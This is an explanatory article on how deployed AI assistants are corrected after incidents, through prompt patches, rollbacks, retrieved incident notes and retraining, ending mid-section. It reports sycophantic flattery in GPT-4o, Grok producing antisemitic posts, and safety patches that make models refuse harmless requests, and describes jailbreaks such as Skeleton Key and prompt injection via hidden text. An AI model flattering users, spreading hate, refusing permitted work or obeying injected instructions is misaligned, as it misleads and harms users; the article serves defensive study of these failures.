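# Correcting a deployed AI model after an incident: prompt changes, retrieved notes and retraining

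## Where a deployed model can be corrected

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text before it and from billions of learned numbers called weights. Companies deploy these models as assistants, which sometimes fail, for example by misquoting a price or flattering a user into a bad decision. A failure counts as an incident once someone has observed it and can describe it. In ordinary software, a programmer would find the faulty line of code and rewrite it, but a language model has no such line. Stanford researcher Eric Mitchell explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) that developers do not know which of the billions of weights to adjust when a model makes a mistake. However, a deployed assistant has other parts besides its model, and developers can change those.

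### The path of one request

In an invented example, an online shop runs its customer assistant on a model rented from an AI company. The shop takes back full-price goods within 30 days and sale goods within 14. A customer who bought a lamp in the sale 20 days ago asks whether she can return it, and the assistant says yes.

Before her question reached the model, the shop's software added text to it. The software started with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the shop wrote once and that accompanies every conversation. It then searched the shop's help pages and inserted the passages closest to her question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. All this text forms the model's context, and the model computed a reply from the context and its weights. Many deployments add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens incoming questions and outgoing replies and can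 block either.

Each of these places allows a different correction.

| Place | Fix for the refund error | Who can make it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | A prompt patch: one added sentence with both return periods | The shop | Hours, mostly testing |
| Retrieved text | A corrected help page, or an incident note with the wrong answer and the right one | The shop | Hours to a day |
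| Weights | Further training on refund questions with correct answers | The AI company, or the shop if it has access to training | Days to weeks for the shop's own version, months for the general model |
| Guard classifier | A check that blocks refund promises on sale goods after day 14 | Whoever runs the guard | Days |

The times are estimates, but an incident in April 2025 gives a sense of the scale. An update had made the model GPT-4o markedly more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. This rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so waiting for the next ordinary round of training could easily delay a fix by two months.

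OpenAI's developer guide *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* describes two ways retrieval can fail. The search can supply the wrong passage or surround the right one with irrelevant text, or the model can receive the right passage and still misuse it. The guard can withhold the wrong answer about the lamp, but another part of the system has to supply the right one.

Customers are finding it harder to get access to the weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable for closing the company's self-serve training service. Organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, those without recent use lost access on July 2, and no customer can start a new training job from January 6, 2027. A customer without access can switch to a model with downloadable weights. Otherwise, it can correct the model only through text and filters.

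### How text changes an answer

Adding the sentence about sale goods changes the answer without changing any of the model's weights. Researchers call this general ability in-context learning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) defines it as learning new tasks from examples in the input, without updating the model's parameters. Instructions and notes work through the same mechanism.

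The model turns each piece of text (a token) into a list of numbers (a vector). In every layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a small network with fixed weights then transforms the result. Adding "sale goods, 14 days" to the context changes the vector that attention passes to this network, which changes the output.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what this amounts to. Write $x$ for the current token, $C$ for the added text, $A(x)$ for the output of attention without that text and $A(C,x)$ for the output with it, and $W$ for the first matrix of weights in the network that follows. With the text present, the network computes $W A(C,x)$. It would reach exactly the same result without the text if someone replaced $W$ by $W + \Delta W$, where

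$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(A(C,x)-A(x))$, the difference the text made. $\Delta W$ is the smallest matrix that produces this difference, and it leaves the effect of $W$ unchanged in every direction perpendicular to $A(x)$. The update is a mathematical equivalent of adding the text, and no computer carries it out. It differs for each token and disappears when the text is removed. The formula above covers a simplified layer; Innocenti and Achour extended the result to later layers, every position in the text and more realistic components.

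The equivalence holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, so it cannot explain why a trained model would make good use of a note. Testing is needed to find out whether it does.

Because the correction is text, it can also be reused with other models. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes an experiment that turned a model's planning mistakes on 60 problems into plain-language notes and appended them to the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 then did substantially better on 100 problems it had not seen. Corrections built for DeepSeek-V3 also worked for other model families without rewriting.

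### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. In the supervised kind, each example pairs a request $x$ with the wanted reply $y$. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) gives the standard objective, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to the wanted reply. The training program repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. If the data pair the lamp question with "no, sale goods have 14 days", that reply becomes more probable. Other replies shift too, because the model uses the same weights for every subject. OpenAI's developer guide advises starting with 50 or more examples and warns that they must closely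 match the inputs the model will receive in use.

Reinforcement learning needs a way of scoring replies instead of a set of finished ones. The model writes replies, a reward function $R(x,y)$ scores each of them, and the program changes the weights to raise the expected score:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

For the shop, $R$ might be 1 when a reply states the correct return period and 0 otherwise. OpenAI uses both methods to train ChatGPT. It first applies supervised fine-tuning on good responses written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for correctness, safety, user approval and other qualities.

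Research reviewed in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests that supervised fine-tuning often over-specialises a model and weakens its general abilities. Reinforcement learning tends to preserve more of those abilities, though it can narrow the range of things a model does. Most of that research used single-turn tasks, so it is weaker evidence about assistants that act over many steps. Developers can also use a knowledge edit, a small weight update for a single fact that doesn't require a full training run.

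### Four standards and two rates

*Reliability* is how often a fix works on the failure that prompted it. It has to be a rate because, as OpenAI's *Model optimization* points out, a model's output varies from run to run and its behaviour shifts between versions. One correct answer about the lamp proves little, so the shop should ask many times. *Generality* is how far the fix extends to new forms of the same failure, such as the question in Spanish or about a kettle. *Locality* is how far it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, so that a full-price lamp still gets its 30 days. *Auditability* is how well someone else can establish what the developer changed, why, and with what effect. An outsider can read an added sentence but would learn almost nothing from a list of altered weights.

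For safeguards against misuse, two rates do much of the work:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour}}{\text{attacks attempted}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests wrongly blocked}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

The share of attacks that get past a guard and the share of ordinary requests it refuses mean little separately, because a guard that blocked everything would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both for a guard around the company's model Claude. Of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, 86% succeeded without the guard and 4.4% with it. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the guard raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

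The false positive rate is hard to measure in live use because requests are not labelled as harmless or harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, but the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on all production traffic, including any harmful requests. As long as a guard refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones, the production figure slightly overstates the false positive rate, but it is a reasonable estimate.

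A fix must change the answer where the change belongs and leave other answers alone, and it can do well on one of these standards and badly on the other. Mitchell's example was an edit to make a model name Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister. An edit that is too weak works for only one wording of the question, while one that is too strong makes the model answer "Sunak" even when someone asks about the prime minister of India.

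A correction written as text can also change answers it was not meant to change. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) placed rules such as "if food is described as weird, then the label is negative" in front of restaurant reviews that a model had to classify. Accuracy rose from 50% to 68.7% on reviews where the rule applied, but the model kept its original answer on only 63.8% of reviews where it did not. When the researchers trained a separate component to determine whether a rule applied, both figures reached 100% on these controlled tests. The model was small by present standards, and current models follow instructions far better, but a correction in the prompt still relies on the model to determine when it applies.

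The clearest measurements are for activation steering, which alters the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs, for instance to push it towards refusal, and leaves the text and weights unchanged. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered, and generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless lookalikes of each request. On Llama 8B, one steering method raised refusals of the harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5%, but the share of harmless lookalikes that the model did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, dropped by only 0.07 points, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the extra refusals of harmless prompts.

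How broadly a correction generalizes also depends on whether it is in the training data or the context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts about fictional celebrities, either as training data or as text in the context. The training data put the name before the description, and the test asked for the name from the description. Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning and near perfect with the facts in context. Adding model-written rephrasings and inferences to the training data closed the gap. However, in experiments with artificial formal languages, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning did better on new cases that resembled the training data, that the two methods did equally well on unfamiliar cases, and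 that in-context learning was more sensitive to the choice of symbols. The celebrity result seems more relevant to a refund rule, which is a fact that customers ask about in many different ways.

### Facts, habits and attacks

The wrong answer about the lamp could have different causes. The simplest is that the model had the wrong fact, because it never received the 14-day rule or received an old version. Someone can look up the right answer and state the correction easily, but the model may not carry it through to related answers. For example, a model that learns of a new prime minister may still name the old one's children when asked about the prime minister's family. Supplying the relevant text is usually enough to correct a missing fact. OpenAI's guide compares this to taking a textbook into an exam, and fine-tuning to attending months of classes.

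Or the assistant may have the rule in its context but give way because the customer sounds hopeful. This is an unwanted habit, and it may be visible only as a tendency across thousands of conversations, with no single reply bad enough to report. The guide gives an example of how differently habits respond to correction. GPT-4 could already correct Icelandic sentences, but inconsistently, scoring 62 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the reference corrections. Three examples in the prompt raised the score to 70, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised it to 87. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model lowered the score by four points. Habits can also spread beyond the setting that produced them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fondness for goblin metaphors to a reward meant for one optional "Nerdy" personality. The metaphors increased at nearly the same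 relative rate in replies without that personality.

The remaining possibility is that somebody caused the error on purpose. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and prompts the model to produce what its safeguards should block, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in role-play or a cipher. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, to divert it from the user's task. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling a screening system to approve it. The shop might receive a forwarded receipt with "refund this order" in white letters. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that defences against prompt injection try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. Unlike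 wrong facts and bad habits, attackers also respond to a fix, so a success rate measured on last month's attacks may be a poor guide to next month's.

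## Changing the prompt or rolling back in the first days

A team handling an incident first reproduces the failure, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a new instruction has stopped it. The team then decides whether a prompt patch can contain the failure, checks whether a good earlier version exists, and releases the chosen change in stages.

To reproduce the wrong answer about the lamp, the shop needs everything that was in the model's context at the time, including the retrieved help pages and earlier messages, as well as the model version and settings. It also has to repeat the question, because replies vary. If the error appears in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

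$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an error occurs in 5% of runs, ten attempts have only a 40% chance of revealing it. The shop would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance.

Anthropic struggled with this step in spring 2026, when users of its coding agent, Claude Code, complained that the quality of its work had fallen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

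| Change | Released | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make replies faster | March 4 | April 7 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated the deletion at every turn | March 26 | April 10 |
| A new instruction limiting the length of replies | April 16 | April 20 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints formed no clear pattern. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to trigger. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and has since said that more employees will use the exact version that customers get.

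Once the shop can trigger the lamp error, it can add the sentence about sale goods to the prompt and ask the same questions again, which quickly shows whether a patch is worth pursuing. If the failure began with an update, the shop can roll back to the version before it, but no version without the failure exists if the shop never gave the model the 14-day rule. Rolling back also removes everything else the update brought, including any fixes for older failures. The shop can try either change on a small share of customers first, compare their conversations with everyone else's, and widen the release if nothing gets worse.

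### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update combined changes in how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

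OpenAI staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was behaving badly. They changed the system prompt late that night and started the rollback on Monday the 28th. The rollback took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI says it changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but there is almost no evidence of how well this worked. Its account gives no measurements, such as the rate of flattering replies before and after the change. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, and the rollback began so soon afterwards that later improvements cannot be credited to the prompt.

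The case for the rollback was stronger because the cause was in the weights, the fault had arrived with a known update, and the previous version was available. OpenAI could protect users without first knowing which reward was responsible, and it was still investigating when it published its account on May 2.

A staged release had failed to prevent the incident. Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. Flattery is hard to catch this way because the people receiving it may rate it highly. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and consider an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

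### Grok's instructions

An instruction can also help cause an incident. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". WBHM's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself ‘MechaHitler’* reports that xAI had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt the weekend before, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction on Tuesday, July 8.

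xAI's own explanation blamed other instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a software update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 brought a set of outdated instructions back into use, where they remained for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot. To find the lines responsible, the company used ablation, which means removing parts of a system and testing what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the result. One line encouraged Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another was to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third was to reply like a human and be engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI's explanation was that they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

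The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't include failure rates for Grok with and without each line, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lines contributed. Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably also played a role.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that a fix would probably require retraining and called response filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" (Click2Houston, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, 2025). Ringer thought the posts probably came from an early release of a new model, Grok 4. If xAI's later account is correct, removing the outdated lines eliminated the immediate trigger, but it did not fix the weakness that led the model to praise Hitler when instructed to match the tone of a conversation.

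Musk had also found prompting inadequate. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to steer Grok between "woke" answers and "mechahitler" with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. But in tests by the New York Times, xAI's updates had by July 11 moved Grok's answers further to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy, according to The Decoder. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A prompt can evidently change a model's behaviour a good deal on some subjects and very little on others.

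xAI had run into trouble before because prompts are easy to change. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer quoted in Fortune (2025) said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, and that the company reverted the change once users pointed it out. In May, when Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification.

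### Side effects of one line

Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote too much, so the company patched the prompt with a line limiting the length of its replies. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it runs a program or opens a file) and 100 words in its final reply unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm. After the release, Anthropic ran ablations with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company removed the line four days after introducing it.

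A small instruction about length probably did make a coding agent worse at coding. The evidence is imperfect because Anthropic does not name the test or say how many others it ran, and in a large set one score may fall by chance. Anthropic also says the instruction hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes. However, the same drop in two models makes chance less likely, and there is a reasonable mechanism, since Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Other experiments have found far larger effects. In one by Mittal, reviewed in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a requirement about the form of the answer cut a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

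Patches meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests have a side effect of their own. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as refusing, answering or asking for clarification. Write $H$ for the share of harmful requests that a model refused and $F$ for the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The researchers calculated

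$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily, whether or not a request is harmful. The average $c$ was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering, and all 13 models had a lower $c$ with the refusal prompts. The effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent.

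If $d'$ stays at 2.4, which is close to the averages in the study, this change in $c$ raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. Writing the prompts more clearly also made models refuse more without reliably improving their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The three leading commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result is more reliable for the ten open-weight models.

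### Patches with a stated condition

One way to limit side effects is to decide separately whether a patch applies. Murty and colleagues designed their 2022 system around this idea, which is why it scored perfectly on the controlled restaurant reviews. Every patch had the form "if $c$, then $q$", with a condition and a correction. One component, the gating head, estimated the probability $g(x,c)$ that the condition held for an input $x$. Another, the interpreter head, made a new prediction $I(x,q)$ from the input and the correction. The system then mixed the new prediction with the model's original one, $f(x)$:

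$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\,I(x,q) + [1-g(x,c)]\,f(x)$$

One of their patches was "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Suppose that the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 20% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and the gate gives a 90% chance that the patch applies. The combined prediction is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 87.5%. If the sentence is instead "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" and the gate gives a 2% chance that the patch applies, the same two predictions combine to 21.5%, so the patch has almost no effect.

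The researchers trained both components once, on artificial examples. Developers could then add or delete patches without further training, and the system applied whichever patch had the highest gate value. Two patches raised accuracy on reviews that mentioned star ratings from 93.1% to 94.5%. Patches for slang such as "the bomb" raised accuracy on reviews that used those words from 89.1% to 93.2%. Seven patches raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches, from 65.5 to 72.9 on a task of deciding whether a text described two people as married.

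Fine-tuning needed up to about 100 labelled examples to match the gains from one to seven patches. For the slang, 16 were enough, but as the researchers added more examples, the fine-tuned model did significantly worse on sentences that used the words literally. Simply placing the slang patches in front of each review also lowered accuracy, to 85.2% on the slang reviews and to 70.1% on the literal sentences, where the unpatched model had made no mistakes.

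Six of the seven marriage patches reduced the score when used alone. The gate often overestimated how likely a lone patch was to apply, but with all seven available it usually ranked a better one highest. OpenAI saw the opposite when changes that looked good separately failed together. Both cases are reasons to test a patch alongside everything else that will be in use.

The model in these experiments, T5-large, only classified short texts. How well a current assistant applies a condition written into its prompt depends on what else is in the prompt, what the user wants and how long the conversation is.

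### Many instructions, conflicting instructions and long conversations

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three requirements or fewer.

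Failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all of them falls as requirements are added. A model that meets each of seven requirements 90% of the time will meet all seven only $0.9^7$, or 48%, of the time. Conflicts between particular requirements were not the main cause of this decline. Planning the answer first did not help. Letting a model correct itself, or choosing the best of five attempts, delayed the decline by only one or two requirements.

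*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a different mixture of rules. Five were fixed, including a word count and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of replies that obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
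| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The models here did far better with ten rules than Vasileva's did, which suggests that no fixed number of instructions is safe. The limit depends on how reliably the model follows each one. Most lines in a real system prompt are probably easier to follow than a ban on the letter "e", and many matter only in some conversations.

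Models also follow an instruction more reliably when it applies to only part of the output. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) measured the weighted share of requirements that models met when drafting documents. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each requirement belonged to a named section and 0.71 when the requirements applied to the whole document. No model scored above 0.85 on the whole-document tasks, although they contained far fewer requirements. A condition like "if the customer bought the item in a sale" narrows an instruction in a comparable way, but *LIFT* did not test such conditions, so it supports narrow patches only indirectly.

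The lamp's owner might insist that the assistant confirm a 30-day return. Developers generally want the model to follow the system prompt in such a conflict, but it often doesn't. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) put one task in the system prompt and a conflicting one in the user's message. Before special training, six models produced exactly the response the system prompt required in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. Some other replies matched neither task, often because the model attempted the right one but made a mistake. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, of eight models, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and the rest showed no effect of where an instruction came from. Those conflicts concerned formatting and style, so the split may differ for refunds or safety. Instructions to ignore commands hidden in documents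 have the same weakness.

Models also follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, most of them open-weight. When the user gave a single instruction in the first turn, average accuracy fell 26% by the last turn. When the user introduced up to three instructions one after another, it fell 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% and 40% respectively. Replacing an instruction with a new one restored accuracy to its initial level, but accuracy then often declined faster than before.

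Models seem to stop following prohibitions sooner than instructions to do something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging session in which Mistral Large 3 was told to include an incident number and avoid bullet points. At turn 13 it included the number in every reply but used bullet points in 63% of them, although nobody had tried to trick it. The researchers found a significant difference between the two kinds of instruction in three of four models. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed the prohibition throughout.

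### Writing and retiring a narrow patch

The shop can add the correct rule for sale items to the prompt, along with the rule for full-price items: "If the customer bought the item in a sale, the return period is 14 days. For full-price items, it is 30 days." The second sentence is included because the first is most likely to disturb answers about full-price items. A broader instruction such as "Be careful with refunds" doesn't specify which conversations it applies to, and might make the model hesitant about ordinary returns. Stating the return periods is also safer in a long conversation than a prohibition such as "Do not promise refunds on sale goods".

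If the prompt already promises 30 days on everything, the shop should rewrite that sentence instead of adding one that contradicts it. This also keeps the number of instructions down. In long conversations, the shop's software can repeat the rule next to the customer's latest message. Kutomanov reviews an experiment in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share of requirements that models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. But the best position varies by model. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, fell by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and did not measurably change for Claude Sonnet 5.

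Before releasing the patch, the shop should run the lamp question, reworded versions of it, questions about full-price goods and a broad set of ordinary requests, each with and without the patch. Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and applies model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for. If a change might reduce quality, the company also adds a waiting period and releases the change gradually.

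A patch can fail without anyone noticing. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) gives an example of a prompt with eight instructions in which the model ignored four and no error appeared. The shop therefore has to look for signs in the conversations themselves:

- The old mistake returns, perhaps only when customers reword the question, push back or have been chatting for a long time.
- Customers with full-price goods start hearing about 14 days, or the assistant refuses more harmless requests.
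- Other instructions begin to slip after the new one goes in.
- Staff keep adding exceptions to the patch, or stronger wording.

Asking the assistant whether it knows the rule is a poor check because a model can recall a constraint correctly and still break it, as *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out. A second model may judge replies too generously. In one experiment that Kutomanov describes, a judging model found that 65.7% of replies followed all ten instructions, while a program that checked them found that 21.3% did.

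If the shop keeps adding exceptions, it should look for another fix. A prompt line that patches a trained habit, like the one about goblins in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, leaves the cause in the weights, so it may have to stay until a retrained model arrives. The shop can then run the original test cases without the line and delete it if the failure does not return.

If developers don't also record why they deleted text from a prompt, the same text may come back. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to make politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder found a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt.

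## Retrieving notes on past incidents

A prompt patch is included in every conversation, and models miss more instructions as the list grows. An incident note is included only when a similar case comes up, so the shop could keep notes on hundreds of past mistakes and show the model a few at a time. The fix then depends on the search finding the right note as well as on the model following it.

### From an incident to a note

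Staff first write down what the customer asked, what the assistant replied and what it should have replied. They also state when the note applies and when it doesn't. These are two notes they might write about the lamp:

| | Good note | Overbroad note |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A customer asks to return an item bought in a sale. Not for full-price or faulty items. | A customer asks about a return. |
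| What happened | The assistant agreed to take back a sale lamp after 20 days. | The assistant was too generous. |
| What to do | Sale goods have 14 days, so decline after day 14. Full-price goods still have 30. | Be strict about returns and do not promise refunds. |
| Source | Returns policy, confirmed by the returns manager | None |

Either note would probably stop the assistant from accepting the lamp. But the overbroad one would also be retrieved when a customer wants to return a full-price lamp after 20 days, and it might lead the assistant to turn her away.

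The next step is to index the note. A program called an embedding model turns its text into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question $x$ arrives, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the search compares it with the vector of every stored note $m$:

$$\text{similarity}(x,m)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(m)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(m)\rVert}$$

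Here $\phi$ is the embedding model. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The shop's software adds the highest-scoring notes to the context before the model answers. If the returns policy changes, staff rewrite the note and index it again. If the note causes trouble, they delete it without changing the others.

The search and the model can each fail. Suppose the search returns the right note 90% of the time, and the model follows it 95% of the time when it is there. The fix then works in

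$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

or about 86% of cases. (Some of the other customers will still get the right answer, because the model doesn't make the mistake every time.) A question that needs two separate notes would succeed only about 73% of the time if the failures are independent. It is worth finding out which step is weaker. Raising retrieval to 99% would bring the total to 94%, whereas raising the model's compliance to 99% would bring it to only 89%. The shop can separate the two by logging which notes the search returned in each conversation.

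### Retrieving examples of refused attacks

Two systems for blocking jailbreaks give the clearest measurements of how well retrieved notes work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced the older one, Safety Context Retrieval, in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*. They started from a weakness of a simpler defence, in which a developer puts the same few refused attacks into every prompt for the model to imitate. These examples may not help against a different attack. For example, the Skeleton Key attack tells the model that it is in an isolated research environment and should answer everything with a warning attached. It succeeded 53.4% of the time without a defence and 42.5% of the time when the prompt contained refusals of ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a harmful request inside a task such as completing some code.

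Safety Context Retrieval begins with a store of 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each with a refusal. When someone identifies a new attack, developers apply it to a batch of harmful requests, have a safe model write the refusals, and add these examples to the store. For each incoming request, the system retrieves the four most similar examples and places them in the context with an instruction to answer safely.

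The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each new attack, they added 100 examples to the store and tested with 100 others. They compared the results with two baselines: Self-Reminder, which uses a standing instruction to behave safely, and In-Context Defense, which uses fixed examples. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three models.

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | In-Context Defense | Safety Context Retrieval |
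|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

The original store also helped against attacks that the researchers had not added to it. For instance, the success rate of PAIR, in which another model keeps refining the attack, fell from 33.3% to 15.9%.

Retrieval worked better than the models' use of the retrieved examples. Once the store held 8 to 16 examples of Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM, nearly all the examples the search returned were of the right kind. Yet Skeleton Key still worked on Qwen 32.6% of the time, against 10.2% for Llama. In most of the remaining failures, therefore, the model seems to have received suitable examples and answered anyway.

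Chen and colleagues don't report how often the system refused harmless requests. This is a serious gap because every example in the store is a refusal, and the search returns four of them for any request, even a harmless one. Average scores on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, but few questions on such tests resemble an attack. PatchBench showed that a model can keep its exam score while starting to refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

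### Storing what to allow beside what to block

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the notes to a guard model instead of the assistant. The guard reads each request with the retrieved notes and decides whether to let it through. In the main experiments, the guard is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Each note lists the conditions for blocking a request and describes similar-looking requests that the guard should allow. For example, under a note about persuasive requests for weapons information, the guard should block requests that use a fictional or academic pretext to ask for operational detail, but allow brainstorming about safety protocols.

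To build the memory, the researchers give the guard a harmful request and a harmless counterpart. A planning model compares the guard's two decisions with the correct ones and chooses whether to create a note, update one, delete one that misled the guard, or do nothing. A second model writes any note text, and ordinary code rejects malformed notes and near-duplicates. The memory holds at most 200 notes.

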